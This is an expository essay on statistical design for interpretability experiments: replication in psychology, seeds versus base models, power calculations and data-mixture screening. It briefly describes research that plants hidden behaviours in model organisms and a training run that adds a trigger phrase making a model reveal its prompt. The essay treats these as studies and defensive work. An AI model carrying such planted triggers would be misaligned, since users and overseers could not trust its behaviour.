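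New seeds don't help if the team has fitted its choices to one benchmark. Bauer and colleagues compared layers on AObench, which they built during the same project. Layer 22 was the best single layer, but layers 21 to 25 together did better, and the full recipe reads several layers. Retraining with new seeds would show whether these gains repeat on AObench. To find out whether those layers are better for reading Qwen3-8B in general, the team would need to test on tasks it hadn't used to choose the layers.

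A team that only wants to release a good oracle can skip the fresh training runs. It can train ten oracles, pick the best on validation data and measure that checkpoint once on new questions. The score is a fair estimate of the released oracle's performance, even if its seed was lucky.

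## What psychology's replication crisis teaches here

In the early 2010s, psychologists began repeating large numbers of published studies, following plans they had fixed beforehand, and roughly half of the findings did not replicate. The debate over why produced many of the ideas that researchers now apply to ablations, such as the specification curve. But psychologists study people, while a mixture ablation compares training runs, so some lessons carry over much better than others.

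### A hundred studies run again

*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015) describes how the Open Science Collaboration, a group of 270 contributors, repeated 100 studies published in three leading psychology journals in 2008. To limit selection bias, the organisers offered teams only a small batch of articles at a time, and a team normally repeated the last experiment in its article. Before collecting data, each team named one key result, asked the original authors to comment on its plan and registered the plan publicly.

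Of the 97 original results that counted as significant, 35 (36 percent) were significant again in the same direction. The replications had an average power of 92 percent to detect the original effects, so about 89 should have succeeded if the original estimates had all been correct. The average effect, expressed as a correlation (0 for no relationship, 1 for a perfect one), fell from 0.40 in the original studies to 0.20 in the replications.

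| Journal and field | Successful replications | Mean original effect | Mean replication effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* | 7 of 31 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| *Psychological Science*, social studies | 7 of 24 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| *Journal of Experimental Psychology: Learning, Memory, and Cognition* | 13 of 27 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| *Psychological Science*, cognitive studies | 8 of 15 | 0.53 | 0.29 |

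Findings in cognitive psychology replicated about twice as often as those in social psychology. The Open Science Collaboration notes that cognitive psychologists more often test the same people in every condition, which tends to give more statistical power for the same number of participants. Using the same seeds in both arms of an ablation follows the same logic. Across all the studies, the strength of the original evidence predicted replication success better than the characteristics of the original or replication team did.

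Many of the 62 findings that failed to replicate could still be real effects, but smaller than the original papers reported. The median replication had a sample of roughly 68. If the true correlation is 0.20, half the average original effect, a study of that size detects it only about 37 percent of the time.

### Larger projects and the newest results

The Many Labs projects repeated fewer findings with far more people. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) repeated 28 studies, each in about half of 125 samples totaling 15,305 people from 36 countries and territories. Fifteen of the findings (54 percent) replicated at p < 0.05, and 14 at p < 0.0001. With samples this large, the threshold hardly affected the result, and low power is a much weaker explanation for the 13 failures.

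The newest large results come from SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, tested 274 claims from 164 papers, published between 2009 and 2018 in fields from economics to education. They obtained a significant result in the original direction for 49 percent of the papers, and for the same share of the 58 psychology papers. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

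In about 10 percent of papers, the replication found a significant effect in the opposite direction. If all the true effects were zero, chance would produce such reversals in only 2.5 percent of papers. So some of them probably reflect real differences between the original study and the replication, or a flaw in one of them.

The success rate also depends on the definition of success. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 definitions and got rates from 29 to 75 percent. The highest rate came from pooling the new data with the old, so the original result counted as evidence for itself. Definitions that require the two effect sizes to agree gave some of the lowest rates, partly because a replication that finds a larger effect counts as a failure.

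People could partly predict which claims would fail to replicate. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that two methods of collecting human forecasts predicted the outcomes with 76 and 78 percent accuracy, while none of three automated methods was consistently effective. A reader's doubt about a result is therefore some evidence that it won't replicate, at least in the social sciences.

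### Low power in neuroscience

Button, Ioannidis and colleagues argued in *Power failure* (2013) that neuroscience studies have very low power on average. They used 49 meta-analyses, each combining the results of several studies on one question. They treated each combined effect as the true one and calculated how often the median-sized study in that meta-analysis would detect it. The median power was 21 percent.

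Low power makes a significant result less credible. Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 200 are true. With 21 percent power they detect 42 of the true ones, and at the 5 percent level they also get 40 false positives from the other 800. Only 51 percent of their significant results are then correct. With 80 percent power, they would detect 160 true effects and 80 percent of their significant results would be correct. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* (2022) gives the general formula,

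PPV = (1 − β)R / ((1 − β)R + α),

where PPV is the share of significant results that reflect true effects and R is the odds that a tested effect is real, here 200 to 800, or 0.25.

Nord, Valton and colleagues (2017), in *Power-up*, reanalysed all 730 studies behind the 21 percent figure and found a similar median power, 23 percent. The median varied widely by type of study, from 11 percent for studies linking single genes to disorders or traits to 50 percent for psychology. The overall median was low partly because it included studies from meta-analyses that had found no effect. If an effect doesn't exist, a study "detects" it 5 percent of the time however many people take part, so low power doesn't show that the study was too small. Without those studies, the median rose to 30 percent.

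*Empirical assessment of published effect sizes and power* (Szucs and Ioannidis, 2017) is a broader survey of 26,841 statistical results from 3,801 papers in psychology and cognitive neuroscience. After a small *Correction* (2021), the median statistical power was 12 percent for small effects, 46 percent for medium effects and 78 percent for large ones.

### One question, many analysts

The football project mentioned earlier shows how far results can differ when everyone has the same data. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues gave 29 teams records covering 146,028 pairs of players and referees. Each team estimated an odds ratio, the odds of a red card for players with very dark skin divided by the odds for players with very light skin. The estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables.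 The analysts' expertise, their prior beliefs and other analysts' ratings of the quality of their work did not readily explain the spread in estimates.

One dataset could be a special case, so Aczel and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, had at least five people reanalyse the data from each of 100 studies. Only 34 percent of the reanalyses found an effect within 0.05 standard deviations of the original, but 74 percent reached the same conclusion. Two percent reached the opposite conclusion, and the rest found no effect or were inconclusive. If ablations behave similarly, analysts should agree more often on whether one mixture beats another than on the number of points it wins by.

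### Preregistration and registered reports

Preregistration means fixing the plan before seeing the data. This makes it harder for researchers to try analyses until one gives a significant result, or to present a surprising result as a prediction.

*Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) compared 193 preregistered studies with 193 non-preregistered studies on similar topics. The share of positive results was 69 percent in the preregistered studies and 68 percent in the others, although the researchers had expected preregistered studies to report fewer. Effects were somewhat smaller in the preregistered studies, but not significantly so.

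Registered reports go further, because a journal reviews the plan and accepts the paper before anyone collects the data. If the researchers follow the plan, the journal publishes the result whatever it is. According to *Practical routes to preregistration* (2025), the journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013 and more than 300 journals now offer it.

Scheel and colleagues (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, looked at the first hypothesis in 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary psychology papers. They found that it was supported in 44 percent of the registered reports and 96 percent of the ordinary papers. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* (2024) cites a separate estimate that 60 percent of registered reports had null results, five times the rate in regular articles.

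A 96 percent rate of positive results is hard to explain without selection. Szucs and Ioannidis calculated a median power of 78 percent for large effects, so roughly 78 percent of results would be positive even if every hypothesis were true and every effect large. But the 52-point gap probably overstates the effect of registered reports, since researchers may choose that format for hypotheses they doubt.

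The contrast with ordinary preregistration is plausible, because a journal can still reject a preregistered study with null results, and researchers can still choose not to publish it. The two comparisons also counted results differently. Van den Akker and colleagues included many secondary results from the ordinary papers, which helps explain why they found that 68 percent of results were positive, while Scheel and colleagues found 96 percent.

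### Larger samples, more sites and shared data

Preregistered studies did tend to be better planned. Van den Akker and colleagues found that 55 percent of them based their sample size on a power analysis, compared with 23 percent of non-preregistered studies, and that their median sample was 216 instead of 116. For a true correlation of 0.20, that difference raises power from about 58 to 84 percent. Researchers who preregister may already be more careful, so preregistration may not have caused the improvement.

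Running a study at many sites provides a larger sample and shows whether an effect depends on the people or place. The closest counterpart in interpretability would be several groups training different base models on the same two mixtures, each using its own code.

Sharing data mainly helps others check the calculations. The Center for Open Science reports that data was available for only 24 percent of 600 papers in the SCORE sample. Reanalysts repeated the original analysis for 143 papers. When the authors had shared both data and code, the reanalysts got at least approximately the same result 91 percent of the time and exactly the same result 77 percent of the time. When the reanalysts had to rebuild the dataset from public sources, those figures fell to 38 and 11 percent.

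None of this shows how much the reforms have improved psychology. The SCORE papers date from 2018 or earlier, before many journals tightened their rules, and the Center for Open Science says only that newer research might do better.

### Disputes over the crisis and its cure

Researchers still disagree about how bad the crisis was. Nord and colleagues accept that many neuroscience studies have too little statistical power, but reject the idea that nearly all do. Tyner and colleagues warn that a failed replication can be a false negative, or can differ from the original in a way nobody recognised as important. They also replicated only positive claims, which tend to include chance overestimates, so some decline in effect sizes was inevitable. They see overconfidence as the problem, since a published result can be worth pursuing without being well established.

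Others think the reforms address the wrong problem. *Psychology needs to get tired of winning* (2022) calls preregistration and open data necessary but insufficient, because psychologists would still be pursuing publishable results instead of solving problems. On this view, even if every finding replicated, the literature could still be a collection of unconnected facts.

That criticism applies to ablations too. A team could establish with 20 seeds that a dataset raises an oracle's score by three points but not learn why, so they wouldn't know whether the next model would benefit. With an explanation, such as that the old questions taught the oracle to guess, they could predict which other datasets should help and which should do harm.

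A result can repeat reliably and still mislead. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that all 12 of the fine-tuned models they checked scored lower than the base model on commonsense questions, by 3.0 points, which looked as if fine-tuning had made them forget an old skill. When they asked the same questions in a more constrained answer format, the models scored 1.7 points higher than the base model. The flaw was in the test and affected all 12 models, so testing another model the same way would not have exposed it.

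### Where training runs resemble participants

Ablations have the same weakness as small psychology experiments, in a more severe form. For two groups of equal size, a correlation r converts to a gap between group means of

d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

standard deviations. The median original effect in SCORE, 0.25, is a gap of about 0.52 standard deviations, which takes about 60 people per group to detect with 80 percent power. The median replication effect, 0.10, takes about 390. Three training runs per arm can reliably detect only gaps of about three standard deviations, six times the median effect that the original papers reported.

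Interpretability researchers also share psychologists' freedom in choosing how to analyze their data, and may have more of it. They can test the same model again in minutes, at another layer and with another metric, while a psychologist can't usually call participants back to ask a differently worded question.

Psychologists have documented in detail how their field rewards positive findings. Van den Akker and colleagues cite evidence that reviewers recommend positive results more often and that other researchers cite them more. In medicine, *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* reports that 98 percent of positive antidepressant trials are published, compared with 48 percent of negative ones. An editorial titled *Registered Reports* adds that researchers have few incentives to run replications.

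The evidence for interpretability is thinner, and nobody has quantified the selective reporting that Barez and colleagues describe. Limits on compute are easier to document. Bauer and colleagues repeated their full recipe only where compute allowed, and Szablewski and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat their seed test on two other model families. A shortage of compute keeps samples small even when researchers have no preferred result.

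### Where the comparison fails

Interpretability researchers can obtain new training runs far more easily than psychologists can obtain new participants. The Open Science Collaboration needed three years and 270 contributors for its 100 replications. A single team could train a hundred oracles for Qwen3-8B in about 1,000 processor hours. Kirouane and Petrocheilos say that the seed test that overturned five of their conclusions required one additional training run.

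A team that can retrain a model overnight can also discard a result it dislikes as a bad run and try again. Psychologists rarely face this temptation on the same scale. Listing the seeds before training and reporting the results from every one prevents teams from discarding runs this way.

A failed replication is also easier to interpret when the subject is a model. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 study that used President Obama in its materials. Someone repeating it years later has to choose between Obama, the current president and the leader of the participants' own country, and critics can blame a failure on that choice. A team with the original code, data and base model can change only the seed. If the gain disappears, critics cannot blame a hidden difference in the participants. This advantage weakens when an experiment depends on a model that only its developer can run,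 as Karvonen and colleagues' experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5 did.

Training can also produce effects larger than almost any in psychology. When given questions in Greek, the base models in Kirouane and Petrocheilos's study reasoned mainly in Greek in 0 of 1,000 cases, while every model they fine-tuned did so in at least 97 percent. Variation between seeds could not plausibly explain that difference, so a single run is enough to establish that the training changed the language of the reasoning.

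### Getting the same number twice

"Replicate" can refer to several kinds of check, and a result may pass one and fail another. The table uses the Center for Open Science's definitions.

| Property | What the researcher repeats | Result in SCORE | Counterpart in a mixture ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | The same analysis on the same data | 74% of 143 papers, at least approximately | Run the same code with the same seed |
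| Robustness | Another reasonable analysis of the same data | 74% of reanalyses reached the same conclusion | Test the same checkpoints with another layer, wording or metric |
| Replicability | The same question with new data | 49% of 164 papers | Retrain every arm with new seeds |

Running the same code with the same seed is a useful test of whether the authors reported their number correctly and shared everything needed to produce it, but it can't show whether the better mixture would win again with a different seed. If mixture A won because of a lucky run, an exact rerun repeats the luck, so any number of exact reruns still counts as one training run per arm.

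Some machine learning researchers swap the meanings of "replicable" and "reproducible", which adds to the confusion. Ulmer and colleagues call an experiment replicable if someone can rerun it and get the same evidence, and reproducible if someone can independently reaffirm the finding. A paper described as "replicable" may therefore offer only its code and seed. Ulmer and colleagues recommend both setting a seed, so that the experiment can be rerun exactly, and training from several initialisations.

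They also encourage researchers to publish trained weights, and suggest that sharing the best or most interesting model will usually be enough. That is enough for using the model or checking its score, but anyone checking a claim about a training mixture also needs the ordinary and disappointing runs, since the best run alone gives little information about how much results vary.

### Bringing the remedies into machine learning

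Kirouane and Petrocheilos recently preregistered a machine learning experiment, though not one in interpretability. They predicted that selecting examples by structure would win by more than 2 points, but the two arms came out half a point apart. The paper's table shows selection ahead, but the caption gives the difference a minus sign. The prediction failed whichever is correct.

Preregistration stopped the researchers from reinterpreting the outcome, but the registered test had little power because each arm had only one run. With as much noise as in the seed test, the arm with selection would have scored more than 2 points higher about 37 percent of the time even if selection had no effect. If selection added 3 points, it would have passed the test only about 56 percent of the time.

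Later in the project they registered three targets for reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for outputs a program can check. The share of answers without the requested final line fell from 24 to 2.5 percent, and the share in which the answer leaked into the reasoning fell from 3.5 percent to zero. Both rates stayed flat in a control version trained with random rewards. The model also became 9.1 points better at obeying an instruction to think in English, but this missed the registered target. Without that target, a reader would probably have counted the improvement as a third success.

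Interpretability has most clearly borrowed psychology's move to larger samples, as in Gerasimov and colleagues' 96 autoencoders. Bauer and colleagues retrained the original oracle recipe, which is close to what a replication team in psychology does, although their team included Karvonen. But they retrained only the full mixture of datasets, not the narrower ones, so their runs do not retest the original claim that adding datasets makes an oracle better.

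## Whether to spend runs on seeds, models or tasks

Suppose a team has enough compute for six training runs on each of two mixtures. It can train six seeds on one base model, or one seed on each of six base models. If the team wants to claim that one mixture is better for language models in general, it will often learn more from using six models, although advice about replication usually favours more seeds.

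### Two sources of variation in a gap

Let Δ be mixture A's average advantage over mixture B across all the base models that the claim covers. The true advantage on any one model differs from Δ, and τ is the standard deviation of those differences. Each training run also adds noise with standard deviation σ. If the team trains n seeds per arm on each of m models, the gap on one model has variance τ² + 2σ²/n, and averaging over m models divides this by m:

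τ²/m + 2σ²/(mn)

Each arm has mn runs in total, so with a fixed budget the seed term stays the same however the team divides its runs. Only the number of models changes the τ² term. The table uses six runs per arm, with σ = 4.4 points from the Greek reasoning models and τ = 3.

| Base models | Seeds per arm on each | Standard deviation of the average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3.9 points |
| 2 | 3 | 3.3 points |
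| 3 | 2 | 3.1 points |
| 6 | 1 | 2.8 points |

Even unlimited seeds on one model would only reduce the figure to 3.0. τ is an assumption, since nobody seems to have measured it for oracle mixtures. If τ were zero, every row would be 2.5, so the choice wouldn't matter.

For a claim about one named model, τ doesn't matter, and running six seeds on that model is the better plan. But if a team runs that experiment and then makes a claim about models in general, its error bar will be too small. It will reflect a standard error of about 2.5 points, when the correct figure for the general claim is 3.9. Even if the two mixtures were equally good on average across models, the team would find a significant difference about 20 percent of the time. With forty seeds per arm, it would find one 54 percent of the time, because more seeds shrink the error bar without making the model any more typical.

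### What one seed per model gives up

Training one seed per arm on six models produces six gaps. A t-test on the average gap is valid because the spread of the gaps already includes both sources of variation, but the team can't separate the two. With the values above, the gaps would have a standard deviation of about 6.9 points. The spread would be the same if the mixture helped every model equally and σ were 4.9, or if training were perfectly repeatable and τ were 6.9. In the first case everyone should use the better mixture, and in the second they should check it on their own model.

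The design also shows almost nothing about any one model. Training noise alone gives the gap between two single runs a standard deviation of 6.2 points, so if the better mixture loses by five points on one model, the loss may be due to chance. With only six gaps, the true average advantage would have to be about 10 points for the t-test to have 80 percent power.

Three models with two seeds each look like a good compromise. The standard deviation rises only from 2.8 to 3.1, and the repeated runs give a separate estimate of σ with six degrees of freedom. Subtracting σ² from the variance of the three gaps gives a rough estimate of τ². This estimate uses only three models, but it helps the team judge whether variation between runs or between models is the bigger problem.

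*DECoVaC* (Boquet, Delisle and colleagues, 2019) describes a general tool for this kind of separation, the linear mixed model. It treats each score as an average for its condition plus random offsets, for example for the seed and the training settings, and estimates how much each offset varies. The researchers applied it to 9,000 training runs of image classifiers that learn from a few examples. The standard deviation was 4.2 points for the settings offsets, 0.6 for the seed offsets and 2.1 for the unexplained remainder. Seeds could matter more than this comparison suggests, because the researchers drew the settings at random from fairly wide ranges, and the seed offset captures only the part of a seed's effect that is the same in every run that uses it.

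New base models also tend to cost more than new seeds. A test like Taboo, for instance, needs a fresh set of model organisms for every base model. If preparing a model costs k times as much as training one pair of runs, a fixed budget gives the most precise average with about

n = √(k × 2σ²/τ²)

seeds per arm on each model. With σ = 4.4 and τ = 3, that is two seeds when preparation costs as much as a pair of runs, and four when it costs four times as much. One seed per model is the best choice only when preparation is cheap or when the benefit differs a lot between models.

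### Varying everything at once

*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* made a more general version of this argument in 2021. If k runs share an arbitrary choice, such as one set of tuned settings, their scores are correlated. Write v for the variance of one score and ρ for the average correlation between scores. The variance of their mean is

v/k + ((k − 1)/k)ρv.

More runs shrink the first term towards zero, but the second approaches ρv. With six seeds on one base model, each seed's gap has variance τ² + 2σ², or 47.7, and the gaps have a correlation of 9/47.7, or 0.19, because they share a model. The formula then gives a variance of 15.5, the square of the 3.9 in the table.

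The researchers tested this on five tasks involving images, text and protein fragments. Averaging as many as 100 runs that differed only in their initial weights was at best about as precise as averaging two runs in which everything varied, including a new hyperparameter search. They then used a single hyperparameter search but varied all the other sources of randomness, such as the data split and the order of the examples. Averaging these runs was as precise as averaging between 2 and 100 fully independent runs, depending on the task, and took about a fiftieth of the computing time of 100 fully independent runs. They did not vary the base model, but the same algebra applies to any choice that the runs share.

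None of this supports training each arm once on one model. In simulations based on the same five tasks, the researchers declared a winner whenever a single run led by at least the size of a typical published improvement. This rule produced false positives about 10 percent of the time and missed about 75 percent of the improvements large enough to matter.

### Rankings that changed with the model and the behaviour

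The case for spreading runs across models depends on τ being large relative to σ. The best evidence from interpretability comes from Szablewski and colleagues, although they compared methods of training model organisms rather than mixtures for training oracles. They built 61 model organisms using seven training methods, three behaviours and two base models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B.

The ranking of the methods by how easily interpretability tools could find the behaviour was largely inconsistent across behaviours. Switching the base model left the ranking mostly intact for the preference for Italian food, but changed it substantially for the false facts about cakes and partly for the fixation on submarines. The order of the training data had hardly mattered for the cake models, so extra seeds there would have been a poor use of runs. When the researchers replaced adapted examples about submarines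 with fully synthetic ones, the behaviour generally became harder to find and the ranking changed, even though the models showed the behaviour about as often.

Some results did carry over. The reference versions, which learned the behaviour during the model's ordinary training, were almost always the hardest or second hardest to read with oracles and steering. Distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, had an even clearer effect: oracles identified the behaviour 16.3 percent of the time in distilled models and 41.1 percent in the others, and distilled models scored lower for every behaviour on both base models. But the drop ranged from 5.3 to 55.0 points. Someone working with a fourth behaviour could reasonably expect distillation to make it harder to find, but could not predict by how much.

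Two base models are too few to estimate τ, and both are small. The data-order test covered only the cake behaviour, so σ may be larger for the other two behaviours.

If the benefit of a mixture varies between behaviours, or tasks more generally, with standard deviation ω, testing on b tasks adds ω²/b to the variance. Adding base models doesn't reduce this term if they are all tested on the same tasks. For activation oracles, adding tasks often takes less compute than adding seeds or models, because a trained oracle can be tested on any number of tasks. With ω = 4, going from three tasks to twelve would cut the standard deviation due to this term from 2.3 points to 1.2.

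### What is supposed to carry over

The formula treats base models as random draws from a population, but researchers use whichever models developers have released. Six models from one family share much of their design and training data, so they provide less evidence than six independently drawn models would. Adding models also doesn't help much if it is unclear how the claim applies to them.

Trott deals with this second problem by distinguishing five ways in which a finding about one model might hold in another:

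- **Function:** some component does the same job.
- **Position:** it sits in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth.
- **Development:** it appears at a similar point in training.
- **Relation:** it interacts with other components in the same way.
- **Configuration:** it corresponds to a similar region or structure in the weights.

Trott looked for attention heads that attend to the immediately preceding token, using nine seeds at each of four sizes of Pythia. These heads consistently appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly two billion tokens. The curves showing how strongly heads attended to the previous token had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. Some of that agreement is expected, because any two curves that start low and rise once will correlate strongly. The layer in which the heads formed was less consistent. In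 the smallest model, it was the third layer under some seeds and the fourth under others.

Trott deliberately chose a simple component and closely related models, where generalisation should be most likely to succeed. The test also measured only where the heads attend, not whether the model uses them.

Claims about mixtures need the same kind of precision. "Mixture A is better" could mean that it wins on most models, that it gains about three points on each, or that it helps mainly with open-ended questions. The distillation result held in direction but not in size, and the same might be true of a mixture's advantage.

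Trott also considers the objection that automated tools will make general claims unnecessary, because researchers can analyse each new model. This objection has some force for mixtures. A team with an 8-billion-parameter model can compare two mixtures in a day or two, and the answer will be more relevant than an average over other people's models. General claims matter more for a 70-billion-parameter model, where a single oracle takes 90 hours to train.

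### Choosing data with small runs

Developers of language models face this problem at much greater expense, so they often compare datasets on small models and train the large model on the best one. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) measured how often this works. They trained models on 25 text collections at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three seeds each, or 1,050 models in all. At every size except the largest, they stopped the second and third runs a quarter of the way through.

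DataDecide judged each collection of training data by the average score of the three largest models trained on it, then compared all 300 pairs of collections. Single runs at 150 million parameters identified the better collection in about 80 percent of pairs. Each small run used about 2 percent of the compute of a large one, because training compute grows with the number of parameters times the number of tokens, and both were about seven times smaller. Eight more elaborate methods, which extrapolated a trend from several model sizes, did no better for the same compute.

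Some of the remaining 20 percent may not be errors in the small models' predictions. At the largest size, the standard deviation between seeds was as high as 2 points for some collections. At that level, the difference between two three-run averages has a standard error of 1.6 points, so for close pairs it is uncertain which collection is better at the largest size.

The success rate depended heavily on the test, and Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues used the same models to work out why in *Signal and Noise* (2025). They defined a test's signal as the largest difference between any two models' scores, and its noise as the standard deviation of the score over the last few checkpoints of a run, with both divided by the average score. Neither alone predicted much about the share of pairs that small models ranked correctly, but their ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with it.

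They also tried replacing accuracy with a measure based on the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. The table shows how well models with 150 million parameters predicted the ranking at 1 billion.

| Test | Signal-to-noise ratio, accuracy | Pairs correct | Signal-to-noise ratio, probability | Pairs correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy (science) | 21.0 | 93.0% | 64.6 | 93.0% |
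| HellaSwag (completing a passage) | 11.8 | 74.3% | 14.9 | 95.3% |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 5.5 | 55.0% | 48.0 | 80.0% |
| Minerva MATH | 1.9 | 51.0% | 88.6 | 90.0% |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 1.2 | 46.0% | 7.0 | 76.7% |

The best and worst of 25 identical recipes would differ by about 3.9 standard deviations through chance alone. If runs vary about as much as checkpoints do, a test with a ratio below 4 may therefore contain no information about the data. The two maths tests have ratios below 4 when scored by accuracy, and small models predicted how recipes would rank on them no better than chance.

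The probability measure may also have made the target easier to predict. Magnusson and colleagues found that two maths benchmarks became predictable only when they scored the large models by probability as well. A team that cares about correct answers would then have reliable predictions of the wrong measure.

Measuring noise from the checkpoints of one run is attractive because it needs no extra training. To check this method, Heineman and colleagues trained twenty more models with 1 billion parameters, ten with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. Tests whose scores varied more between checkpoints also varied more between seeds, with an R² of 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order. This is good evidence that checkpoints can identify the noisy tests, but it doesn't mean that the standard deviation between checkpoints equals the one between seeds. If the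 learning rate falls to zero at the end of a run, as in many recipes, the last checkpoints may be nearly identical even though another seed would have ended somewhere else. Checkpoint noise therefore needs to be checked against at least a few reruns before it replaces σ in a power calculation.

In any case, averaging the last few checkpoints improves results for little extra compute. When Heineman and colleagues did this for both the small and the large models, the share of pairs ranked correctly on the average of all 30 tests rose from 68.9 to 71.3 percent.

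### Several experiments in one run

In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) propose saving money by putting many data experiments into the same training run. They retrained a model with about 1.5 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens and included ten experiments. One added facts about fictional entities, another leaked the answers to benchmark questions, and a third planted a trigger phrase that made the model reveal its prompt. Together the experiments changed 1.8 percent of the data. Five of them repeated earlier studies and reproduced the main findings. On 10,000 questions that the experiments did not touch, the model scored 55.15 percent, compared with 55.51 percent for the original model.

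Combining experiments in one training run works only if they are independent. Bordt and Pawelczyk define this as each experiment's outcome having the same distribution whichever of the others are present. To test it in advance for each of their ten experiments, they briefly train a partly trained model on that experiment's data and check whether the outcomes of the other nine change. They found no significant effects. Benchmarks, however, did interfere with one another, and training on the answers to ARC Easy raised accuracy on the harder ARC Challenge by 6.2 points.

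Bordt and Pawelczyk expect interference when an experiment changes a large share of the data or when two experiments target similar behaviour. A typical mixture ablation does both. Context prediction made up 60 percent of the original oracle mixture, and every dataset in it was meant to improve the same scores. The method is better suited to narrow questions, such as whether a few hundred examples teach an oracle to recognise one kind of secret. Planting several behaviours in one model organism would be riskier, because a tool that uses the average change in activations would pick up all of them at once.

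Experiments in one run also share its luck, so adding more of them doesn't replace a second seed.

A factorial design gets more information from each run without this problem. Suppose a team has twelve runs to test two changes to a mixture. It could train four baselines, four models with one change and four with the other, and each estimated gain would have a standard error of 0.71σ. Or it could train three models with neither change, three with each change alone and three with both. It could then compare six runs with six for each change, which would reduce the standard error to 0.58σ. Each estimated gain would average the gains with and without the other change. The design also roughly indicates whether the two changes overlap.

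### When a single run is enough to choose candidates

Using one seed per arm is easiest to justify when a team screens many mixtures and then tests the winner on fresh runs. Suppose the mixtures' true averages vary as much as repeated runs of a single mixture do, both with a standard deviation of σ. If the team trains ten mixtures once each and picks the highest scorer, its choice will beat the average mixture by 1.09σ on average. If it instead trains five mixtures with two seeds each, its choice will beat the average by 0.95σ. Trying more mixtures therefore helps more than measuring each one better, provided that the extra mixtures are as promising as the rest. This advantage disappears when the mixtures differ by much less than the noise, but in that case choosing the best one makes little difference.

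The same reasoning gives a meaning to the 80 percent in *DataDecide*. For scores that follow a bell curve, the share of pairs in the right order is

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π,

where ρ is the correlation between the screening score and the true result at full scale. A share of 80 percent corresponds to ρ = 0.81. Picking the top scorer then captures, on average, 81 percent of the advantage that a perfect ranking would offer. At 55 percent, the rate for SocialIQA scored by accuracy, it captures only 16 percent, and the team might as well choose a mixture for its price.

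Screening is sound when the test separates mixtures clearly and rankings from the screening runs hold at full scale. A team can check the test by training one mixture two or three times and comparing the spread in scores with the differences between mixtures. Before looking at the scores, it should also set a rule for failed runs, such as repeating any run whose loss spikes suddenly. Otherwise one bad seed can eliminate the best mixture, and nobody will notice because the team never trains that mixture again.

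In the example with ten mixtures, the winner's screening score would be 2.18σ above average, and half of that would be luck. New seeds remove this bias, but a mixture may also have won because it suits the base model used in screening, and that advantage will appear again under every new seed. For a general claim, the confirmation runs should include base models that were not used in screening. A team could screen ten mixtures on Qwen3-8B and then train the winner and the baseline with two seeds each on three other models, for a total of 22 runs. The team could report the average gap between the winner and the baseline in the last twelve runs as evidence about the winner, but it would have little evidence that the other nine mixtures were worse.
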